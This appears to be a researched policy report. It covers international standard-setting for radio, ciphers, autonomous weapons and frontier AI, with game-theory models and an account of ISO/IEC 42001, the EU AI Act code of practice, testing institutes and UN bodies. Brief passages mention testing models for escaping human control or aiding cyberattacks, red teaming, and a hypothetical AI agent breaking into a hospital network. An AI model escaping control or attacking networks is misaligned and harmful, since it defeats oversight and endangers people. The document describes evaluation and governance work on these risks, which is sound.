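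Autonomous weapons are closer to the difficult end of that range. A country that gives them up would gain some protection against accidents in its own forces, but none against an opponent's drones. There are also few physical stocks to count and destroy, because the difference between a weapon that waits for a human and one that does not may be a software setting. The case for a separate treaty therefore depends more on indirect effects. Members could refuse to buy or host prohibited systems, manufacturers might avoid designs they could not sell to much of the world, and governments outside the treaty might find open use more embarrassing. The landmine treaty gives some evidence that this can happen, since many states that never joined it stopped exporting mines.

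Supporters of a move can also point out that staying means delay. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding instrument in 2026, and Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) quotes a plea to delegates on the opening day to "seize this moment". The CCW now offers a text in 2028, and its legal force is unknown. The Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process like those of 1997 and 2008. Norway has experience with such processes, but a treaty on that model would start without the United States and Russia, and quite possibly without Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel.

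Under Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama suggested exploring, a majority of parties can call a special conference on a new protocol, but adopting the protocol would still take consensus.

Supporters could follow the arms trade precedent by negotiating in the CCW until 2028 and, if one or two states then refused to make the text binding, asking the General Assembly to vote on it. This would work only if the text were worth adopting by then, and it may contain very little because Russia and the United States can weaken each paragraph as the group drafts it.

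## Why did some agreements hold while others stalled?

Delegates in Berlin finished a radio treaty in one autumn in 1906, while the CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without deciding whether to adopt binding rules. The two bodies differ in membership and voting rules, but political scientists usually look first at what each government would gain by breaking a rule once it exists.

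### Coordination and restraint

In a coordination problem, everyone loses without a common rule, whereas in a restraint problem, each side gains by breaking the rule while the others keep it. Scholars usually call a restraint problem a Prisoners' Dilemma. Duncan Snidal argued in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) that too many scholars treated it as the only obstacle to cooperation.

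Suppose countries A and B share a border and must choose between two frequency plans. Plan 1 suits A's existing transmitters and plan 2 suits B's. If they choose different plans, their signals interfere with each other and neither benefits. Each cell gives the yearly benefit to A, then to B.

| | B uses plan 1 | B uses plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses plan 1** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses plan 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

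An outcome is stable if neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone. If both use plan 1, switching alone would lower A's payoff from 4 to 0 and B's from 2 to 0, even though B prefers plan 2. Plan 1 is therefore stable, and so is plan 2 by the same reasoning. The two countries will keep to whichever plan they adopt without inspectors or penalties, but they have difficulty choosing one.

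Now suppose A and B agree to limit a useful weapon.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking the limit in either case, and so does B. The only stable outcome is for both to break it and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

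Repeated dealings can sustain the limit, because B can answer a breach by dropping its own restraint. Over ten years, A gains 30 by keeping the limit. If A cheats and B responds after two years, A gains 5 a year for two years and 1 a year for the other eight, or 18 in all. If B takes seven years to find out, A gains 38. A does better by cheating if B takes more than five years to discover it.

Whether a government keeps to a limit also depends on its patience. Suppose the agreement has no end date and A values each year half as much as the one before. If B responds to cheating after a year, keeping the limit and cheating are each worth 6 to A. A less patient government would cheat, and a government fighting for survival may well be less patient.

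Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting negotiations into one type or the other. Governments can write almost any treaty in several ways, so they first have to settle the terms, and most agreements then need enforcement as well. In Fearon's model, each side holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in. The two possible deals give A either a larger share *x* or a smaller share *y* of a benefit worth 1 a year. Each year without a deal costs the two sides *c₁* and *c₂*, and they discount the future at a rate *r*. Unless one side gives in at the start, the expected wait is:

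(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

If the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, each side loses 0.2 a year from delay and the discount rate is 10% a year, the wait for an agreement is four years. At a discount rate of 5%, it is eight. Patience makes a limit easier to enforce but harder to agree, because a government that expects to live with the terms for decades has more reason to hold out. If each side loses 0.7 a year from delay, the wait at 10% falls to two years. Larger losses from delay may be part of why the United States and Europe settled the overlap between GPS and Galileo within about three years, when both were designing satellites, while ITU members whose companies file for the largest constellations can let the argument over fees continue.

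Fearon's model also implies that governments have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect a deal to be unenforceable. They may hold out indefinitely or agree to terms they don't intend to observe. The long talks on autonomous weapons could therefore be hard bargaining over rules that would last, or talks that some parties never expected to matter, and the meetings would look much the same to an outsider in either case.

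Martin concluded in *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (1992) that organisations open to many states can solve coordination problems efficiently but are poorly suited to collaboration problems, where states can gain by breaking an agreement. The ITU's frequency tables and the CCW's deadlock are both consistent with this.

### Who gets their preferred rule?

The frequency table does not show which of the two stable plans the countries will adopt. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that power decides. He compared broadcasting, satellite observation of the Earth, the radio spectrum and telecommunications. In his account, states in these areas were divided by disagreement over who would get the better terms, not by mutual suspicion. In broadcasting and Earth observation, where power was unequal and states shared no basic principles,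 they created no common regime. In the spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle matters alone, they created rules and changed them as power shifted.

Suppose one cell of the table changes because A's home market is so large that plan 1 is worth 3 to A even if B refuses to join. A now does better with plan 1 whatever B does, since it gets 4 or 3 from plan 1 and at most 2 from plan 2. B's best reply is to accept plan 1, which is worth 2 to B. The second stable outcome disappears without A having to threaten anyone.

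The 1982 vote on satellite television supports Krasner's argument, because the countries with the satellites did not need the majority's consent. Radio spectrum is different because even a weak country can interfere with a strong neighbour's signals. The ITU's rules can also give a small state leverage, as when Tonga forced Intelsat to bargain by filing for satellites that existed only on paper.

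Power is harder to measure in the standards committees. The United States got Dual EC into an ISO standard but later failed with Simon and Speck, although its economic weight had changed little in between. Judging power by who won makes the explanation circular, so the argument needs a measure of power that doesn't depend on the outcome.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, proposed one. In *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy* (2007), Drezner defined great powers as governments that regulate large markets, which then meant the United States and the European Union. Companies adapt to their largest customers, so those governments' rules spread. Four outcomes follow from whether the great powers agree and how other states line up:

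| Great powers | Other states | Outcome | Drezner's example | Closest security case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly agree | Harmonised standards | Technical side of the internet | Power limit that protects aircraft beacons from navigation satellites |
| Agree | Resist | Club standards | Financial rules | Matching controls on quantum computers |
| Disagree | Form camps behind each | Rival standards | Genetically modified crops | Two versions of the telecommunication regulations |
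| Disagree | Widely divided | Sham standards, which exist in name only | Online content | UN principles on satellite television |

The case in the last row fits only loosely. Like a sham standard, the UN principles had little effect, but most of the large markets were on the same side and lost the vote.

Drezner also allowed for the cost of changing an existing system. If A already uses plan 1 and B uses plan 2, and switching costs either of them 3, neither will switch for a gain of 2. This is why governments have never agreed on one electrical plug. The cost of switching also counted against WAPI, since manufacturers already had 802.11i.

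Drezner argues that weak states can block a decision in a body with universal membership, but that this makes little difference because strong states can take the question elsewhere. Russia's vetoes at Wassenaar largely fit this argument, since Russia's market is small and the governments with the technology went ahead without it. The argument fits the CCW much less well, because Drezner measures power by market size, and moving to another forum would not give other countries control over Russia's army. In a later chapter, Drezner added China to the great powers and concluded that any truly global economic rule now needs its support.

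Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thought Drezner's model was right about 75 to 80% of the time but wrong about the internet. In *Drezner muffs Internet governance* (Internet Governance Project, 2007), he pointed out that European governments and the ITU had opposed TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, and that the US government had only partly supported it. The model predicts rival standards in that situation, but TCP/IP won because researchers and companies adopted software that worked.

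### Influence inside the committee

Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, found that American companies were less successful than European ones in international standards bodies, although market size would predict about equal success. In 2001 and 2002 they surveyed 1,385 standards managers and technical experts in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. Most respondents in both regions expected standard-setting to keep moving to the international level, but while 93% of the Europeans thought it should, only 52% of the Americans did. American companies also reported more often than European ones that the first drafts of new ISO and IEC standards differed from what they already did.

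Büthe and Mattli's explanation is that European institutions resemble ISO's, while American ones do not. A European country usually has one national standards body, which passes news of proposals down to companies and sends a single position back up. The United States has several hundred competing organisations, which sell their own standards and share information only with their members. Respondents rated early involvement by far the most important reason for success. ISO committees settle the scope of a standard first and do not normally reopen finished stages, so latecomers can change only details.

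This theory explains WAPI's defeat fairly well. China sent a finished system to a fast-track ballot, which skipped the stages where other countries might have shaped it or learned to trust it. Dual EC is a harder case, because the Americans intervened late, but they brought a developed text and were united in their position. Simon and Speck contradict the theory. The NSA took part from the start and two of the ciphers' designers edited the draft, yet the project failed because other experts distrusted the agency. Competitors in the five industries surveyed, which included chemicals, steel and medical devices, had little reason to suspect a hidden weakness in a proposed standard.

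*In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002), by the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, examines how consensus worked in world trade talks. Every member formally had a veto, but Steinberg found that the United States and the European Community dominated the agenda. Members opened each round under the formal rules, with roughly balanced results, but strong states closed it by applying pressure from outside those rules, which Steinberg called "invisibly weighting" the process. When the round that created the World Trade Organization ended in 1994, for example, the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement for the new one, so countries that refused the new package would have lost their existing trading rights with both.

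Steinberg also explained why strong states tolerate a rule that gives every member a veto. They learn from the discussions what others will accept, and formal equality makes the result easier for weaker members to defend. According to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005), consensus favours the status quo, and some members can maintain a veto more easily than others. A small country under pressure from its main trading partner may drop its veto within days.

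The final night of the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons fits this account. The majority that wanted a treaty gave way, while the United States and Russia were content with existing law and had little to lose by waiting. Wassenaar's 1998 decision on encryption fits only in part, because the United States could not make Germany and others accept key escrow.

### The cases compared

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) attributes cooperation to the payoffs, the prospect of future dealings and the number of players. The table includes the payoffs and the number of players, and adds visibility and military exemptions. An essential state is one whose refusal would defeat the agreement's purpose.

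| Case | Type of problem | Are breaches visible? | Essential states | Military exemption | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio frequency rules | Coordination | Yes, by measurement | Any state whose signals reach others | Yes | Mostly held |
| Satellite filings | Coordination over scarce places | Yes, by counting satellites | A few launching states | Yes, sometimes misused | Held, with heavy over-filing |
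| GPS and Galileo signals | Coordination | Yes | Two parties | No; a military signal was the subject | Held |
| Cipher standards at ISO | Coordination | No, a flaw can be hidden | Enough for a two-thirds vote | No | Dual EC adopted, then removed; Simon and Speck refused |
| Jamming of satellite navigation | Restraint | Usually | Each jamming state | Yes | Israel accepted limits; Russia continued |
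| Encryption exports | Restraint | Rarely | Every country with skilled programmers | Not needed; only exports covered | Mostly abandoned from 2000 |
| Hacking-tool exports | Restraint | Rarely | Every spyware exporter | Not needed; only exports covered | Partial |
| Quantum and chip-tool exports | Restraint | Partly, at customs | A few suppliers | Not needed; only exports covered | Adopted outside Wassenaar |
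| Landmines | Restraint | Mostly | Each member's likely enemies | No | Held for most; five states left |
| Autonomous weapons | Restraint | Rarely | Leading military powers | None agreed | No binding rules |
| Satellite television | Principle | Yes | States with satellites | No | Adopted by vote, little effect |
| Telecommunication regulations, 2012 | Principle | Yes | States with large networks | Not at issue | Two versions in force |
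| Starlink in Iran | Principle | Yes | Norway and the United States | Not at issue | Unresolved |

The last three disputes fit neither payoff table, because one side preferred no rule to the one on offer. Hulvey (2022) studied this in a statistical analysis of state votes on the telecommunication regulations. China and the United States had both presented a technical treaty as a choice about the state's role in running the internet, and governments that strongly preferred state direction then supported the changes.

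Otherwise, an agreement's type is a good guide to whether it held. Three of the four coordination rules have held. Among the attempts at restraint, only the matching export controls on quantum computers and chip tools still include most of the states essential to them, and those controls are little more than two years old.

Among these cases, only the ITU rules contain a military exemption, and nearly every state has accepted them. The landmine treaty had no such exemption, and several states with the largest armies did not join. This is consistent with the idea that exemptions increase participation. But all three cases with an exemption come from the ITU, so the exemption's effect cannot be separated from the effects of the organisation's age, its staff or the need for a clear radio signal.

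Jamming seems to fit this pattern worst, since a coordination rule forbids it and neighbours can often trace the source, yet it continues. The coordination table assumes that both countries lose when signals collide, but a state that jams an enemy's drones wants the collision. Jamming is therefore a problem of restraint, even though a coordination treaty covers it. Being able to trace the source helped in Israel's case, but Lithuania's measurements have not stopped Russia, because Lithuania has no useful way to respond. Jamming Russian airliners in return would endanger Lithuania's own.

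Italian FM stations have no military justification for the interference they cause. They probably do it because they keep their audiences while foreign listeners suffer most of the disruption, so there is some temptation to break even ordinary spectrum rules.

Cipher standards fail for another reason. Everyone gains from a shared cipher only if nobody can secretly read the messages it protects, and members cannot tell from the text of a proposed standard whether its proposer can do so.

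The landmine treaty did better than the restraint table predicts because the table was wrong for many members. For a country with no plans to lay mines, keeping the ban was the best choice whatever others did. That changed for countries that came to fear an invasion, such as Russia's neighbours.

Several agreements succeeded partly because they involved few parties. Two parties settled the overlap between GPS and Galileo, and three governments worked out the limits on Israel's jamming. COCOM had 17 members, but they shared a common enemy. In small groups a breach is easier to notice and each member's conduct matters more. But a small agreement doesn't cover countries that develop the technology later, as the Europeans found with China's BeiDou.

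### Limits of the comparison

Thirteen cases are too few to separate five possible causes, and several causes often changed at once. ISO rejected WAPI in 2006 and accepted its cipher in 2021. In between, outside experts had 15 years to study the cipher and China's market grew enormously. Either could explain the different outcome. The landmine talks similarly combined a two-thirds voting rule, like-minded members and a weapon that many armies could do without.

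Hindsight also affects the labels. Calling jamming a restraint problem after Russia has ignored the Board does not explain why Russia ignored it. Fearon complained that most of the work in such models lies in deciding what each side prefers. Preferences can also change, which neither payoff table allows for. The United States, for example, gave up most of its encryption controls largely because of domestic pressure.

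Whether an agreement held is also a matter of degree and timing. *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, by the negotiation scholar James Sebenius, criticises treating cooperation as all or nothing, because this hides who gained and how much more the parties could have achieved. The encryption controls ended in failure, but by Diffie and Landau's reckoning they had served American intelligence for forty years. A comparison made in 2020 would have counted the landmine treaty as a success, since no state had yet left it.

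Researchers have far more cases to study for ordinary standards. The dissertation *The Politics of International Standardization* introduces a database of ISO's standardization process and concludes that political, economic and strategic factors all drive the work. Nobody outside Wassenaar could build a similar database for its control lists, because proposals that fail there usually leave no public trace.

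## Which international bodies are now working on rules for frontier AI?

The ITU and ISO/IEC have added AI to their work, and governments have set up several new bodies for it since 2023. Some of the resulting texts are management standards, which set out the procedures an organisation should have, such as who must approve a new AI system and how staff record its risks. Others are attempts to measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network.

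Laboratories need common rules for measurement because small choices in method change the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of five. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 89%, because the chance of ten failures is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Both laboratories would be reporting honestly, and certifying the developer's management procedures would not reconcile their results.

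### The ITU and Resolution 214

The ITU's main mandate on AI is *Resolution 214* (2022), which members adopted in Bucharest. Under it, the ITU is to work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies). Its tasks are to help networks run more efficiently with AI, promote the networks that AI services need, share information, train people in developing countries and report to its Council every year. The resolution also refers to the AI work of UNESCO, the OECD and ISO/IEC.

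The resolution does not mention AI governance, regulation, ethics or the safety of AI models. It also has no military clause, and has little need for one, because it instructs the ITU's staff and places no duties on armed forces.

The ITU's AI work has since grown well beyond networks. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in preparation. Many cover network operations, video and images, or city services. The closest to frontier AI come from the ITU's security study group, which is working on threats to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and how to establish an agent's identity. Another group is drafting a benchmark for generative AI in telecommunications. Telecompaper's *Korea advances AI and 6G security standards at ITU-T meeting* reports that in June 2026 South Korea won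 approval in the security group for 14 new projects on AI, 6G security and digital identity.

The ITU also does some work on AI governance. It runs a course in which officials draft five-year governance plans for their countries. With UNESCO, it leads a group of more than 60 UN bodies that has written ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI. It also helps run the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI.

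### The American proposal for Doha

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*). On 25 October, 15 days before the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference opened in Doha, the United States posted its proposed amendments to Resolution 214 (ITU, 2026, *Proposals for the work of the Conference*).

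CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an essay that opposes the US amendments to the ITU's 2022 resolution, says they would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The United States had helped to propose the 2022 resolution, together with Canada and European governments.

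The prohibition would have had little effect on standards for networks or video, but it would have threatened the governance course and the work on ethics, and perhaps the ITU's part in the UN panel and Dialogue. That last role comes from a General Assembly resolution, so the ITU's staff could have received conflicting instructions from two bodies made up of nearly the same governments.

CircleID describes the other five proposals as modest. They came from the African group, the Arab group, the European group of postal and telecommunications authorities, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* (김, 2026), a Korean newspaper essay by a former senior ITU official, reports that Australia wanted more transparency, stable funding and closer Council oversight for AI for Good, the ITU's platform for AI projects and summits.

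European governments also wanted limits on the ITU, but they were protecting rules the EU had already written, while the United States opposed any larger ITU role in regulating AI. The Council of the EU's *EU-holdninger, der skal indtages med henblik på ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026) sets out the EU's positions for Doha. Ministers supported the ITU's AI work within its existing mandate and asked it not to duplicate other bodies. They also wanted its results to fit regulatory frameworks, and cited the EU's AI Act as a model.

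김 argues for a narrow mandate because overlapping work spreads money and responsibility thinly. 김 also cites UN inspectors' figures showing that by January 2026 the ITU had carried out only 40.3% of the recommendations it had accepted from them, the lowest share among 28 UN bodies. But 김 warns against neglecting countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI, and for many of them the ITU is one of the few technical bodies where they have a full vote.

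### What Doha adopted

The conference closed on 27 November 2026. Governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI, according to Arete News. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, writes that the agreement promotes the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", supports international AI standards that make communications more efficient and resilient, and helps developing countries build skills.

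The outcome of the American amendments is not public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the last day but restricted them to authorised users. The press summaries still use "artificial intelligence", but they may not follow the resolution's wording. They add security and standards, which are not in the 2022 instructions, so the mandate has probably grown. They do not mention governance, regulation or ethics, but neither did the 2022 resolution, so the omission does not show whether the American prohibition was adopted.

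Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed the Final Acts. Those figures alone do not show whether any of the 21 that attended but did not sign objected to the text on AI. The United States is still involved in the ITU. *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the country's preferred candidate, the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term as secretary-general during the conference.

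The argument over AI resembles the one over the internet that divided ITU members in Dubai in 2012. Before Doha, the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's engineering bodies, asked in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) whether governments would use the conference to extend the ITU's authority over the internet.

### ISO/IEC 42001: a standard for managing AI

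ISO and IEC do most of their AI work in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which they set up in 2017. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and China takes part through its national standards body, so both leading AI powers are represented. SC 42 has published definitions, guidance on risk and methods for assessing some kinds of AI. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which describes a management system for AI.

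An organisation that adopts 42001 works through a sequence of steps:

1. It decides which of its activities the system covers, writes an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
2. It sets its own criteria for which risks it will accept.
3. It assesses its AI systems against those criteria and considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society.
4. It chooses controls, such as recording where its data came from or giving users a way to report problems. An annex lists 38, and the organisation may leave some out if it explains why.
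5. It audits itself, reviews the results and corrects what went wrong.

An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate means auditors found the required procedures in place. It does not measure how much a Claude model could help someone plan a cyberattack, and it sets no level of ability at which the company must stop.

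A company may list biological weapons or loss of control among its risks, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require it to test for either. This makes sense for a standard that a hospital, a bank and a model developer can all use, but it also means two developers with the same certificate may accept very different levels of danger.

SC 42 is also writing standards on testing AI. One part covers red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Such documents can make tests more consistent, but they don't define which abilities are too dangerous.

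Like other ISO and IEC standards, 42001 has no special rule for armed forces. Its scope covers "any organization, regardless of size, type and nature", which includes a defence ministry.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest requirements for products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The law sets broad requirements, and European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply.

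In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write standards on ten subjects by April 2025. These included risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The responsible committee, JTC 21, missed the deadline. Its draft on quality management was the first to reach public enquiry, in October 2025.

That month the two organisations' leaders decided that some late drafts could be published after a successful enquiry without a separate final vote. Some people involved in the work objected that this cut short the search for consensus. Companies were also pressing the Commission, because they could not prepare for rules without knowing the details. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, partly because the standards weren't ready, and EU lawmakers later postponed them.

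JTC 21 could not simply copy ISO/IEC 42001. That management standard helps an organisation control risks to its own objectives and to other people, and lets the organisation decide which risks are acceptable. The AI Act covers the dangers a particular product poses to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and does not let a company set itself a looser target.

The Act deals with frontier AI separately, through duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Until European standards exist for these duties, developers can rely on a code of practice published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

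The code is closer to a measurement standard than anything SC 42 has published on management. It requires developers to assess whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, escape human control, or manipulate people on a large scale. Developers must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and test against it, but they choose many of the tests and thresholds themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

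Governments outside Europe have no vote on the standards or the code. Foreign companies can take part through European subsidiaries and national standards bodies, and they have a strong reason to, because the Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU.

### The institutes that test models

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023, around a summit at Bletchley Park in England. An international network launched a year later in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and Russia did not join.

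The network's members compare methods and test models together, but they have no treaty and do not vote on binding rules. In their first exercise, several institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method changed the results. In early 2025 they tested models in ten languages, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili or Telugu. A third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking ability.

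These exercises mostly showed how to test models and did not certify any as safe. The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined the models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. The companies had agreed to give them access, and the institutes could not have blocked either release.

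The members' aims have changed since then. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. American officials said it would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its work fairly well, since these governments can cooperate on measurement even when they disagree about regulation.

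### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has two new AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss AI governance. Neither writes technical standards. An advisory board created by the UN secretary-general recommended the panel in 2024, according to the American news site Common Dreams. Governments agreed in principle that September in the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration.

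The UN General Assembly set the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals for three years. It produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, which may describe dangers but not tell governments what to do about them.

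Negotiators disagreed about who should choose the panel's members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes the May 2025 text, under which an independent 20-seat committee would have appointed them. Member states would have elected half of the committee, and the secretary-general would have chosen the other half. In the final version, the secretary-general proposes the 40 names and the General Assembly, where every government has a vote, appoints them.

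In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the panel's list of members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. The panel nevertheless has two American and two Chinese members, the most the resolution allows from any one country.

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule, a single objection would have blocked the panel, but here it did not. The panel still depends on goodwill for its evidence, because many of the most capable models belong to American companies that have no duty to show it unreleased systems or internal tests. Without that access, the panel can assess published research but may learn late about a capability that a developer has not disclosed.

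In December 2025 a General Assembly review of digital policy welcomed both bodies, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The panel first met online on 3 March 2026, and ITU expected it to present its first annual report at the opening Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its 40 members therefore had about four months to organise themselves and write about a fast-moving subject.

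El Salvador and Estonia chaired the preparations for the Dialogue, which the ITU and UNESCO coordinated. It ran alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, and the week's main ITU events drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The next one is due in New York in 2027.

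### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

China proposed another body in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that governments should create a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its headquarters and said the organization would help countries cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and technical standards. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn.

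China already has a vote in the ITU and ISO and a place on the UN panel, but it is outside Wassenaar and the network of testing institutes. Founding a new organisation would give it much more influence over membership, agenda and voting rules than it has as one member of an existing body. Developing countries could gain training and access to Chinese models. Governments that want independent testing would need to know whether the organisation could examine Chinese developers as closely as foreign ones, which Li's announcement did not settle.

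U.S. and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers one use of AI, where both governments have an obvious interest in avoiding accidents. It created no inspections or common test, and neither government could verify the other's nuclear command system without learning its secrets.

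### Which texts leave out armed forces and security agencies

The General Assembly limited the UN panel and the Dialogue to the "non-military domain". The EU's AI Act exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army still has to follow the Act for its civilian business.

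The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has gone further than the UN by writing a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Under Article 3, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law.

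These exclusions are broader than the ITU's exemption for military radio, under which armed forces must still prevent harmful interference "so far as possible". The AI texts impose no such duty on the military systems they exclude. The CCW's talks cover lethal autonomous weapons, but they also largely leave out an army's use of a model to analyse intelligence or break into foreign networks.

| Body | Main output | What it deals with | Military and security uses | Absent or opposed |
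|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Resolution 214; technical standards | Mostly networks and services | No clause in the 2022 resolution | United States sought to bar governance work |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing an organisation | No exclusion | No leading AI power |
| CEN-CENELEC | Drafts for the AI Act | High-risk products and their makers | Excluded by the Act if "exclusively" for those purposes | Governments outside Europe have no vote |
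| Network of institutes | Joint tests | Measuring models | No general exclusion | China, Russia |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Annual scientific report; discussion | Reviewing evidence and policy | "Non-military domain" only | United States voted against the panel's members |
| Council of Europe | Framework Convention | Governments' legal duties | Defence excluded; national security largely exempt | China, Russia |
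| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposal of 2025 | Cooperation, rules and standards | Not settled in the proposal | Not settled in the proposal |

The testing institutes are the main exception, because several of them study dangerous capabilities for their governments' security. This gives them access to classified expertise on weapons and cyberattacks that a UN scientist or an ISO committee would not have. It also limits what they can publish. Governments outside the network have reason to doubt results they cannot check, just as ISO's experts doubted the NSA's ciphers when the agency would not fully explain them.

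## Could international standards govern dangerous capabilities of frontier AI?

Governments can use a common test to measure how well a model breaks into computer networks, but the test doesn't determine whether the developer may release that model. Agreeing on a test is a coordination problem like those states solved for radio, but agreeing on a limit requires the kind of restraint that troubled export controls and weapons talks, because a government that ignored the limit while its rivals kept it would gain an advantage.

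### Common methods, terms and reports

Governments and developers could agree on test methods, definitions and a format for evidence without limiting anyone's models. A shared test method would set how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use. Shared definitions would let two regulators mean the same thing by "serious cyber capability". A shared format for evidence would list what a developer hands over with each result, such as the exact version of the model and a full record of every attempt. The developer could then test once and send the same file to regulators in London, Brussels and Tokyo.

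The ITU offers useful precedents for AI standards. Its 2003 limit on the combined power of navigation satellites applied to one quantity that any government could check. Its procedure for interference complaints tells each country where to write and provides a neutral office if the two sides can't settle the matter. AI incident reports need a similar procedure. If an AI agent running in one country breaks into a hospital's network in another, the hospital's government has to know whom to contact and what to send. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, asked for common measurements and incident reporting protocols. The next day António Guterres told the General Assembly that the leading AI countries must share information on new safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

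However, AI developers have less incentive to cooperate than radio operators do. A ship that transmits on the wrong frequency can't get its messages through, but a developer that uses an unusually easy test loses nothing, and its model may look safer than a rival's. A developer that reports an incident faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors learn from the incident without facing either.

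Companies also have secrets to protect, even when they cooperate with outside assessors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A foreign government reading the assessment has to trust METR's judgement of evidence it cannot see, and METR found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

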